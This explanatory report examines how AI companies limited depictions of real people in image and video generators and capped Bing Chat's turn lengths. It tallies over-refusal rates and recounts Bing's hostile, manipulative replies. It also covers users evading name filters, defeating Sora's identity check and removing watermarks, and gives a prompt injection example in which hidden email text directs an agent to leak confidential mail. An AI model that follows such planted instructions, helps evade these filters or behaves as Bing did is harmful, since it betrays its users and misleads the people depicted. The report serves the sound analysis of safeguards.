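Midjourney had told users not to make images for political campaigns or to influence elections, but it had no policy against depicting politicians. It later promised to block pictures of Biden and Trump before the election. When the Center retested Midjourney for *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), it still produced misleading pictures of the two men in 50% of tests. Sometimes the researchers only had to add punctuation to the prompt to get around the block. This suggests that the filter looked for exact names, a weakness that an output classifier is meant to cover.

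OpenAI kept its block through the election. It estimates that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day. That figure doesn't show how many requests got past the block, and OpenAI did not say how many of the rejected pictures would have been harmful. Some users presumably wanted to deceive voters, but others may have wanted something harmless, such as a cartoon for a birthday card.

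It is hard to tell whether blocking images of public figures prevented harm. In October 2023, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for disinformation over the previous year. The limits might have worked, or people spreading disinformation might have had better tools. The block would not have stopped one of the most damaging fakes of that period, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, because it showed no public figure. The picture spread online in May 2023 and briefly moved the stock market, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

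### Why OpenAI dropped the block

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which is part of the GPT-4o model. It could produce pictures that looked like photographs, transform uploaded pictures, and follow detailed instructions. These abilities made it more useful for deception than its predecessors. In many cases, it could also draw a public figure from a text prompt alone.

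Even so, OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would not block pictures of adult public figures. It would apply the same rules to them as to edits of photographs of other people. It would still try to block photorealistic pictures of underage public figures, as well as violent, hateful or erotic material that broke its policies. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI called this approach "more fine-grained" than the old block and said it would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

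Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change more fully in an essay she published that week, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She described it as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm.

Jang's first point was that a company's staff are poor judges of what people should create. She wrote that after launches, OpenAI's employees had repeatedly discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight. Her second point was about how companies weigh benefits against risks. Staff had asked whether people really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone. Jang thought the question was flawed because it meant small everyday pleasures had to be justified against a hypothetical worst case. Her third point was that refusals cause losses that nobody sees. If a tool refuses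 to draw something, the joke, lesson or idea that would have come from it never exists, so nobody can complain about losing it.

Jang said OpenAI wanted its policies on public figures to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status. Jang argued that blocking public figures forces the company to decide who is "important enough" to protect, whereas an opt-out list lets the people whom the model can depict decide for themselves.

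This last argument is a fair criticism of the DALL·E 3 approach, which relied on a list of specific names. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide whether a mayor or a minor actor belonged on it. Jang's general point about trade-offs also has some support in OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation. The company reran thousands of conversations from external red teamers with and without the chat model's own refusals. It also tested AI-generated prompts and prompts based on real-world scenarios.

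| Source of prompts | Chat model's refusals | Outputs that broke policy | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red teamers | Off | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| External red teamers | On | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| AI-generated | Off | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| AI-generated | On | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Off | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | On | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the extra refusals cut violations by about a third but more than doubled the number of permitted requests the system refused. Jang is therefore right that caution has a downside, at least for requests near the boundary. On prompts based on real-world scenarios, the system hardly ever refused wrongly, but 6.8% of the outputs broke policy even with every safeguard on. Her claim that OpenAI now had more precise tools is fair when it comes to avoiding wrong refusals, but less convincing when it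 comes to preventing harm.

These tests also can't show that dropping the block was right, because they measure how well the system follows OpenAI's policy. Once the policy allows pictures of politicians, a realistic picture of a politician at a meeting that never happened may count as a success. OpenAI has to decide whether such a picture is acceptable, since red teamers can only find out whether the system can make it.

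Jang made an exception to her argument for minors, saying OpenAI had chosen to "play it safe" with them. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children. A classifier sorted uploaded pictures into those showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting many wrongful refusals for the sake of safety. In a test, it identified 97% of the pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as showing a child did not show one.

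OpenAI also blocked requests to imitate the style of living artists, without requiring the artists to opt out, and called this a "conservative approach". A user could ask for a picture of a living politician but not for one in the style of a living painter. This weakens the argument that OpenAI's staff should not be the arbiters, since they were still deciding which groups to protect by default.

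### Who has to act under an opt-out

BGR immediately criticized OpenAI for letting ChatGPT create deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people) so easily. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison wondered whether many public figures would rush to opt out.

The main difficulty with an opt-out is that it puts the burden on the person in the picture. They have to know that the product exists, realise that it can draw them, find out how to object, and do so before somebody makes a harmful picture. They may have to repeat this for every other company with a similar product. The rule is the same for everyone, as Jang wanted, but it is much easier to use for a film star with an agent than for a local politician or a retired athlete, who may not have one.

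The model probably can't draw a private individual from a name, but a user can upload a photograph of a neighbour or a former partner. In a comment under Jang's essay, one reader asked her about opt-outs for "normal" figures. An opt-out list probably wouldn't help them unless OpenAI could recognise their faces in uploaded pictures, which would mean collecting biometric data on people who had asked to be left out.

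OpenAI's limits on sexual, violent and hateful pictures protect people whether or not they opt out. Not opting out therefore matters only if a harmful picture gets past those filters, or if a picture does harm without breaking the rules. The second case is harder to deal with. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found a request in Midjourney's public database for a "journalistic photo" of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin playing golf. Such a scene isn't violent or sexual, and whether it misleads anyone depends largely on the caption, which the user can add after leaving ChatGPT.

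Requiring consent in advance would also have serious drawbacks, because few politicians would agree to appear in satire. The opt-out already creates a milder version of this problem. OpenAI defended the change partly as a way to allow political satire, yet a politician who dislikes being mocked can opt out. A possible compromise is to let private people and entertainers opt out of all images, but let office-holders opt out only of those that could pass for photographs.

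The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that Jang's reasons didn't fully explain the change. Competitors were more permissive, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, put almost no restrictions on image generation. American attitudes to content moderation were also shifting, and AI companies were under pressure to be "less woke". OpenAI's new policy was still stricter than Grok 3's, because it stopped blocking images based on who they depicted but kept limits on what those people could be shown doing. The Decoder offered no internal evidence that competition or politics drove the decision, but the explanation is plausible, particularly since OpenAI had also loosened its rules in 2022 when rivals had fewer limits.

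### Real people in the 2026 image models

By 2026, OpenAI was treating fake pictures of real people as a growing risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, OpenAI warned that without safeguards the model's realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including political and sexual ones, and said that such pictures break its usage policies. OpenAI did not restore a general block on public figures, and the card does not mention public figures or the opt-out.

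OpenAI tested this model with prompts designed to produce all kinds of forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times to reach a consensus. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 658 of those, or 96.1%. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 87.5% of them. About 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes, but the standard mode relies more on its filters, while in thinking mode the model more often responds to a bad request with a harmless picture.

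OpenAI gave no separate results for real people in April. In September, its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers two models called Sunburst and Flare, reported results for a related category, "Political". For prompts in that category, users would have seen a forbidden picture in 0.35% of cases with Sunburst and 0.71% with Flare, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0.

On this measure, Images 2.0 failed about three times as often as Sunburst and one and a half times as often as Flare, but each model probably failed only a few times. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in the category. The smallest number that fits all its percentages is 282, which would mean one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for Images 2.0. OpenAI says that none of the differences in how often the models showed users forbidden pictures is statistically significant.

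"Political" also differs from "public figure", since it could include a picture of a ballot box and exclude one of a singer. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" into a category called "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The failure rates in that category were 1.64% for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare, down from 2.08% for Images 2.0. Because the category combines such different content, outsiders can't work out how often the models would produce a compromising picture of a real person.

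OpenAI also relies on measures that apply after a picture has left ChatGPT. Pictures from Images 2.5 carry metadata about their origin and Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID. These can help a journalist or a social media company establish that a picture of a politician is artificial, if they check and the markings have survived. By then, people who saw the picture may already have believed it.

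## What limits were placed on real people's likenesses in Sora's videos?

OpenAI set stricter rules on depicting real people in Sora, its video generator, than in its image generators. When the first public version came out in December 2024, only some users could upload pictures of people. Sora 2 came out in September 2025, six months after ChatGPT began to draw adult public figures. OpenAI intended Sora 2 to show living people only if they had recorded themselves and consented. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) attributes the stricter rules to Sora's greater realism and to the addition of motion and sound.

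Red teamers' findings influenced the filters on uploaded pictures. There is much less evidence that the findings influenced the consent rule, which didn't cover the dead.

### The first Sora

Sora could produce up to 20 seconds of video from a written description, a picture or another video. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), external red teamers in nine countries tested it from September to December 2024 and made more than 15,000 generations. In an earlier round that year, testers used a model without the product's safeguards.

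The red teamers uploaded many kinds of pictures and videos, including some of public figures, and altered them with Sora's editing tools. They found gaps in the filters on both uploads and finished videos, and could turn a harmless upload into erotic or violent content, or a deepfake. They also worked in stages, using the most worrying video they could get as the starting point for one that no single prompt would produce.

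Uploaded pictures are a particular problem because they already show the person's face. The user doesn't have to name or describe anyone, so a list of blocked names doesn't help.

OpenAI limited the depiction of real people in several ways at launch:

- Only a subset of users could upload pictures or videos of people, and OpenAI monitored them closely. It called this a "likeness pilot".
- Nobody in the pilot could upload pictures of minors.
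- A language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.
- Filters looked for attempts to show people in harmful or misleading ways, and OpenAI set stricter thresholds for uploads that included people.

AP's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only invited testers could make videos of humans. The limit in the system card applies only to uploads, so other users could presumably still use a text prompt to request an invented person.

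The ban on minors depended on a classifier, which failed to recognise 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children in OpenAI's test, or about one in 47.

OpenAI said that red teaming had exposed gaps "to strengthen prior to Sora's release" and had helped it improve the protections for uploads of people. This is good evidence that the findings changed the filters. The evidence that they led to the likeness pilot is weaker. OpenAI justified the pilot by the potential for abuse and did not mention red teamers, and it had already banned uploads of faces to DALL·E 2 for a time in 2022. It probably would have restricted them in Sora even without red teaming.

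### What testers did with Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects, on 30 September 2025 in a social app where people could share their videos. At first, users in the United States and Canada needed an invitation.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) contains much less about testing than its predecessor. The external testers came from OpenAI's Red Team Network, but OpenAI did not publish how many there were, when they worked or how many videos they made. The testers examined the use of people's likenesses, along with subjects such as sexual content and political persuasion. OpenAI said their work led it to adjust prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, but it did not describe any specific findings about real people.

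OpenAI published some measurements of Sora's safeguards. Staff ran thousands of prompts from red teaming through a version of the model that does not refuse requests, then checked whether the safeguards would catch the results. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of forbidden videos and let through 97.6% of acceptable ones.

OpenAI gave no figure for how often Sora 2 would show a person who had not consented. A clip of a famous actor ordering coffee, made without the actor's consent, would break the rule, but it would not fit any category in the results because it is not sexual, violent or political.

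At launch, Sora 2 did not accept uploaded videos or photos of realistic-looking people, and OpenAI blocked requests for videos of public figures. OpenAI said it was also blocking videos of other real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo.

### How a cameo worked

A cameo was a reusable copy of a person's face and voice. OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters". It worked as follows:

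1. The user recorded a short video in the app, showing their face from several angles and speaking. Willison (2025) explains that they had to read out a sequence of numbers, which makes it harder to reuse old footage of somebody else.
2. OpenAI used the recording to verify the user's identity and to capture their appearance and voice.
3. The user decided who else could put the cameo in videos.
4. When somebody with permission did so, OpenAI applied extra safeguards to the video.
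5. The owner could see every video containing the cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts. They could delete a video or withdraw permission at any time.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) promised users control of their likeness "end-to-end". Users chose who could use their likeness, but they did not approve each video before someone made it. If a friend downloaded an embarrassing clip, deleting it from the app would not remove the friend's copy.

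Soon after launch, OpenAI let owners of a likeness add restrictions in their own words, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary", an example quoted by 9to5Mac. Owners still had to anticipate what others might do. *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites reporting that users had made fetish videos of women who had opted in. The videos contained no nudity but showed the women pregnant, inflated or as giants.

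Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, told TIME that it had defeated the identity check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with every person they tried to impersonate. Its chief executive said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools, while OpenAI said the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system. Reality Defender sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to make the attack sound easy. Even so, the check did not reliably establish that the person in the recording was the person giving consent.

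### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

Sora depicted dead people even though they could not record a cameo. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from the police and saying racist things. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams.

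On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company was blocking Sora videos of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that their families should ultimately have control. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that representatives of other historical figures could also ask the company to stop depicting them.

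This was an opt-out, like the one for still images, and many historical figures have no estate to opt out for them. The law also varies by state. In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death.

OpenAI's policy required living actors' consent, but Sora still produced videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Cranston alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The talent agency CAA had already accused OpenAI of exposing its clients to "significant risk", TheWrap reported.

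On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and the main talent agencies issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI didn't explain how the videos had got past the earlier safeguards or publish a test of the new ones.

OpenAI had to change what it allowed to resolve the dispute over King, but the dispute over Cranston arose because its software had failed to enforce a rule that was already adequate.

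### False news without a famous face

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested what people could still make with Sora 2 when they avoided public figures. On 14 October 2025, two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named officials. They asked Sora for a video of each claim and, if it refused, reworded the request up to twice.

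Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers. With so few claims, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, but even the lower figure is high for a product whose rules forbid misleading people.

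The analysts also tried to get around the block on public figures. Sora refused prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October the prompt "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same wording failed on 15 and 16 October, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. The block worked fairly well in this small test of very famous people.

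OpenAI's other defence was to mark each video as artificial. The analysts removed the visible watermark in about four minutes with a free tool, though some blurring remained. Even with the watermark in place, three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them.

### What the published findings had foreseen

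| Problem after launch | What OpenAI had published beforehand |
|---|---|
| Users described public figures instead of naming them | Red teamers had done this with DALL·E 3, and had evaded the first Sora's filters with suggestion and metaphor |
| Sora 2 showed living people without their consent | OpenAI named the risk but gave no failure rate |
| Users made realistic videos of false events | OpenAI named the risk and tested a filter for election content in the first Sora |
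| Users made fetish videos of cameo owners | OpenAI tested sexual content with likenesses, but did not discuss fetish videos without nudity |
| Outsiders fooled the identity check | No finding |
| Users made degrading videos of the dead | No finding |

The published findings were best at predicting tricks with wording, and OpenAI's block withstood most of NewsGuard's few attempts at them.

OpenAI had also foreseen false news, but its test of the first Sora was a poor guide to what users could do with Sora 2. The first model's filter for deceptive election content caught 98.2% of the forbidden material in a test of about 500 artificial prompts. Ten months later, Sora 2 made videos for all three false claims about fraud in Moldova's election that NewsGuard tested. The models differed, and OpenAI did not say whether Sora 2 used the same filter.

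The human rights group WITNESS had pointed to a likely reason when the first Sora came out. Writing in Tech Policy Press, it said OpenAI's account of red teaming focused more on forbidden content than on material that misleads through its context. For example, a video of a man tearing up paper breaks no obvious rule, but it can mislead viewers if someone calls him an election official. WITNESS had previously warned OpenAI that viewers find shaky, handheld footage credible.

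The biggest gap concerns dead people, whom neither system card discusses, although OpenAI's promise to block "real people" seems to include King. OpenAI later gave CyberScoop a narrower description, saying its safeguards protected "a living person's likeness". Red teamers may have raised the issue privately. But if OpenAI had already decided to allow historical figures on free-speech grounds, a tester who obtained a video of King would not have found a broken safeguard. The policy itself would have been the failure, and OpenAI would have needed to ask families or historians about it as well as people skilled at evading filters.

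### The end of the app

OpenAI kept its block on living public figures until the app closed, but it loosened the rule for everyone else. In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), it announced that users could make videos from photos of family and friends. They only had to attest that the people in the photo had consented. OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still if the photo showed a child. However, someone who wanted to misuse a photo of a former partner could falsely attest to consent, whereas a cameo required a recording.

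The next day, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. It wanted to focus its staff and computing power on other products, according to *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026). No good evidence shows that the disputes over likenesses caused the decision. The app and website closed on 26 April, so users had the looser photo rule for about a month. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT.

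Developers using the API never had the cameo feature. Under rules quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Sora 2 API*, they could not generate any real person, and pictures with human faces were rejected. OpenAI scheduled their access to end on 24 September 2026.

Sora may return under another owner. The Information reported a plan to revive it in October 2026 (*OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*). According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up whose founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The start-up wants to sell the technology to filmmakers, but the two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the model itself.

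## Were Bing Chat's turn limits a result of red teaming?

Microsoft imposed Bing Chat's turn limits because early users had run into trouble in long conversations, not because of red teaming. The limits came on 17 February 2023, ten days after the company opened the chatbot to the public. Bing Chat was part of Microsoft's search engine and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Red teamers had attacked both the model and the product before launch, but Microsoft says it learned about the problem during the public preview. Users in India had complained of similar behaviour the previous November, so the company had a chance to find it sooner.

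### What early users met

The preview opened on 7 February, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'*. Chats initially had no length limit. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, soon published a conversation in which the chatbot said it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation, declared its love for him, and tried to convince him that he was unhappily married. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes another exchange, in which Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the user's phone must be faulty. Other users reported that it had given advice on hacking a Facebook account and told a racist joke, according to The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023).

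Microsoft responded on the evening of 15 February with a post called *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that didn't fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few sessions had lasted two hours.

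Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced limits of five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one user question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the earlier conversation.

### Why clearing a conversation can help

A language model writes a reply by predicting which words should follow the text it has received. According to Microsoft's account of its safeguards, updated in February 2024, Bing sends the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of standing instructions called the metaprompt.

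Each turn adds to the text the model continues, which includes its own replies. If Bing has answered three questions irritably, its fourth answer is likely to be irritable too. A user who argues back adds more text of the same kind.

The standing instructions, meanwhile, stay the same length as the conversation grows. If they run to 1,000 words and each turn adds 300, they make up 40% of the total text after five turns but only 10% after 30. These shares don't measure influence, because a model does not weigh text simply by its length, but they suggest why safeguards that consist of written instructions might weaken as a chat goes on.

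Clearing the conversation removes all of its context, including the useful parts. Someone planning a holiday who has told Bing their dates, budget and dislike of flying has to repeat them.

A turn limit also does little about problems that take only one message, such as a user asking how to hack a Facebook account.

### Does the 1% figure support a limit of five?

Microsoft defended the limit by saying that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

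The 1% figure is almost irrelevant to a five-turn limit. If questions and replies both count as messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, so the figure leaves out every conversation of six to 24 turns, which the new limit would have cut short.

*Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports a more useful figure from a Microsoft spokesperson, that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. If that count includes Bing's replies, about a tenth of sessions had more than seven turns and would have hit the limit. So would some of the other 90%, because a session of six or seven turns has only 12 or 14 messages. If the count covers only the user's messages, the result is more worrying, because about a tenth of sessions would have reached the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble.

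Even these figures probably understate how many people wanted long chats, because they covered all sessions up to about 22 February, including several days when the limit was already shortening sessions.

Long sessions also account for a larger share of turns than of sessions. For example, if 90 of 100 sessions lasted three turns and the other ten lasted 12, a five-turn limit would shorten 10% of the sessions but remove 70 of the 390 turns, or 18%.

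Microsoft had reported trouble in chats of 15 or more questions, so a limit of ten would have left a reasonable margin, but it chose five and did not explain why in either post. It may have wanted a wider margin while it worked out what was going wrong.

The daily limit is harder to justify on these grounds. If Bing clears the conversation after every session, it should be no more confused in the tenth session of the day than in the first. Computing capacity may have been a reason. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* suggested that load problems might explain why Microsoft later raised the session limit but not the daily one.

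### What happened before the launch

Microsoft began red teaming in late summer 2022, when it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-4 without additional safeguards. The testers tried to get harmful responses from the model and find ways to misuse it. A second team then put the Bing product through "numerous rounds" of red teaming before the preview, and other testers looked for shortcomings without trying to attack it.

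Pre-launch testing apparently missed the effect of long chats. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft called such chats "not something we would typically find with internal testing". The testers' aims may help explain this. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon has good reason to start a new chat after each failure, and little reason to spend two hours asking the chatbot about its feelings.

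Microsoft's broader defence was that public testing was unavoidable. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios, in a remark quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This is partly fair, because a few dozen testers can't reproduce the variety of conversations the public will have. But Microsoft had already tested a Bing chatbot on members of the public.

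Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, then called Sydney, had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed", as Fortune (2023) reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) quotes another reply from the forum: "I am perfect and superior." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, thought the thread showed all the same misbehaviour that users saw in February 2023.

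The warning seems to have got lost inside the company. A customer service representative replied on the forum by asking whether the complaint was about Bing, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

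The complaints from India support Microsoft's claim that public use uncovers problems that laboratory testing misses. They also weaken its excuse for February, because users in India had reported this problem 11 weeks before the launch. The model in India may have differed from the one Microsoft launched, so the complaints were a reason to investigate but did not prove that the new version would fail.

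OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because inaccurate and strange responses might take time to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

### The safety review in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. The dispute is over whether the trial in India went ahead before the board's review.

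In a June 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the trial had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

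Microsoft later reversed its denial, according to a letter from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter refers to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that an independent member of OpenAI's board learned of the breach from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the breach, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

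This is good evidence that Microsoft skipped a required review for the trial, but much weaker evidence that skipping it caused the trouble in February. Shaw said that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the version released in early 2023. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. If he is right, some of the people responsible for safety knew about the strange behaviour even though Parakhin did not, and an earlier review might not have changed anything.

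### How quickly the limits loosened

Users asked for longer chats almost at once, and Microsoft began raising the limits after four days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

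The dates and figures for the later increases come from trade publications: Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

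By mid-March, users could again ask 15 questions in one chat, the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, and from 25 March they could ask more. The limit therefore guarded against the original problem for less than six weeks. After that, any improvement in long chats had to come from changes to the system itself.

Microsoft had been making such changes. In early March it introduced tags to help the model distinguish the user's words, search results and its own replies, which addressed one of the causes Microsoft had suggested. When Mehdi announced the increase to ten turns, he credited the quality of the chats to engineers' "steady progress". The turn limit was a crude restriction, but using it this way was sensible because it gave engineers time to work on the underlying fault. However, Microsoft did not publish tests showing that each increase was safe.

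In February 2024, Microsoft still listed a turn limit among its safeguards but didn't give the number. The limit had probably stopped affecting most people long before, because 30 turns are 60 messages, and the spokesperson said fewer than 1% of early sessions had reached 55 messages.

### Whether the limits worked

The early limits made two-hour sessions impossible, so they must have prevented some conversations like Roose's. A user could try to rebuild an old conversation by pasting parts of it into a new one, but this took effort and worked only partly.

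It is less clear how much hostile behaviour remained in short chats. About a week after raising the limit to six, Microsoft announced that it had improved behaviours that made Bing's responses "appear defensive or adversarial". Either short chats still had this problem or engineers were preparing for longer ones. Microsoft didn't say how often Bing gave hostile replies before or after the limit was introduced, and it updated the service several times in the same period, so outsiders can't separate the limit's effect from those of the other changes.

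The drawbacks of the turn limits are easier to identify. Users told Microsoft that they could not search as effectively with short chats. At first, even ordinary searches counted towards the daily total. Microsoft had just described "social entertainment" as a promising new use for the chatbot, which was difficult in five turns. The turn limit was not the only thing making Bing less useful, as the update that dealt with defensive replies also fixed behaviours that had "unnecessarily constrained responses".

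### Testing longer conversations

By February 2024, Microsoft was using simulated conversations to measure how often Bing produced harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and an automated agent played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results using guidelines adapted from human linguists' guidelines. Staff refined these until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's.

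This method can cover far more long conversations than human testers could hold, but it still depends on experts to imagine how a conversation might go wrong. Microsoft did not say that the trouble in February 2023 had prompted the method. A test for harmful content might also pass a chatbot that declares its love for a married user, because such a reply need not be violent, hateful or illegal. A year after the launch, Microsoft said it was still evaluating other ways to reduce drift.

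## What did testing change in AI agents that browse and act?

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so they can send a user's emails or spend their money. Bing Chat could be rude to its users, but it couldn't do either of these things. Before releasing their agents, OpenAI and Anthropic found that text on a web page or in an email could make an agent act against its user. Both companies started with few users and limited what the agents could do, and they have since loosened most of those limits. Anthropic published test results to support its main expansions. OpenAI mostly changed its limits when it replaced one product with another, and it cited little evidence for the changes in its announcements.

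### Why hidden instructions are worse for an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it processes as one stream of text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model's input includes both the request and the page, and the model has to distinguish instructions from content. An attacker tries to plant a sentence that the model will treat as an instruction.

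A successful attack on a model that can only talk produces a bad answer, but an agent often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to an email account, a shop or a bank. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use those accounts without stealing a password. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for help answering meeting requests. One email contains invisible text directing the agent to forward confidential messages to a stranger. Any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry such text, and the agent could follow it by clicking buttons, filling in forms or downloading files.

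Even if the model gets no better at spotting attacks, a company can reduce this danger by keeping the agent away from risky sites, not giving it private data, or making it ask before acting. These measures protect the agent's own user, whereas the models that companies withheld in 2026 for their hacking ability mainly threatened other people's systems.

### ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and Instacart so it could book or order things. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), internal and external red teamers found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out prompt injection, send spam and fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse the information they received.

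OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky plugin behaviour and "to inform our decision to gradually deploy access to plugins". This is good evidence that red teaming contributed to the limited release, which began with a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waitlist.

OpenAI also limited two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it couldn't buy anything. Its code interpreter, which ran programs ChatGPT wrote, had no internet access. OpenAI did not say red teamers had prompted either limit, and ordinary security practice could have led to both.

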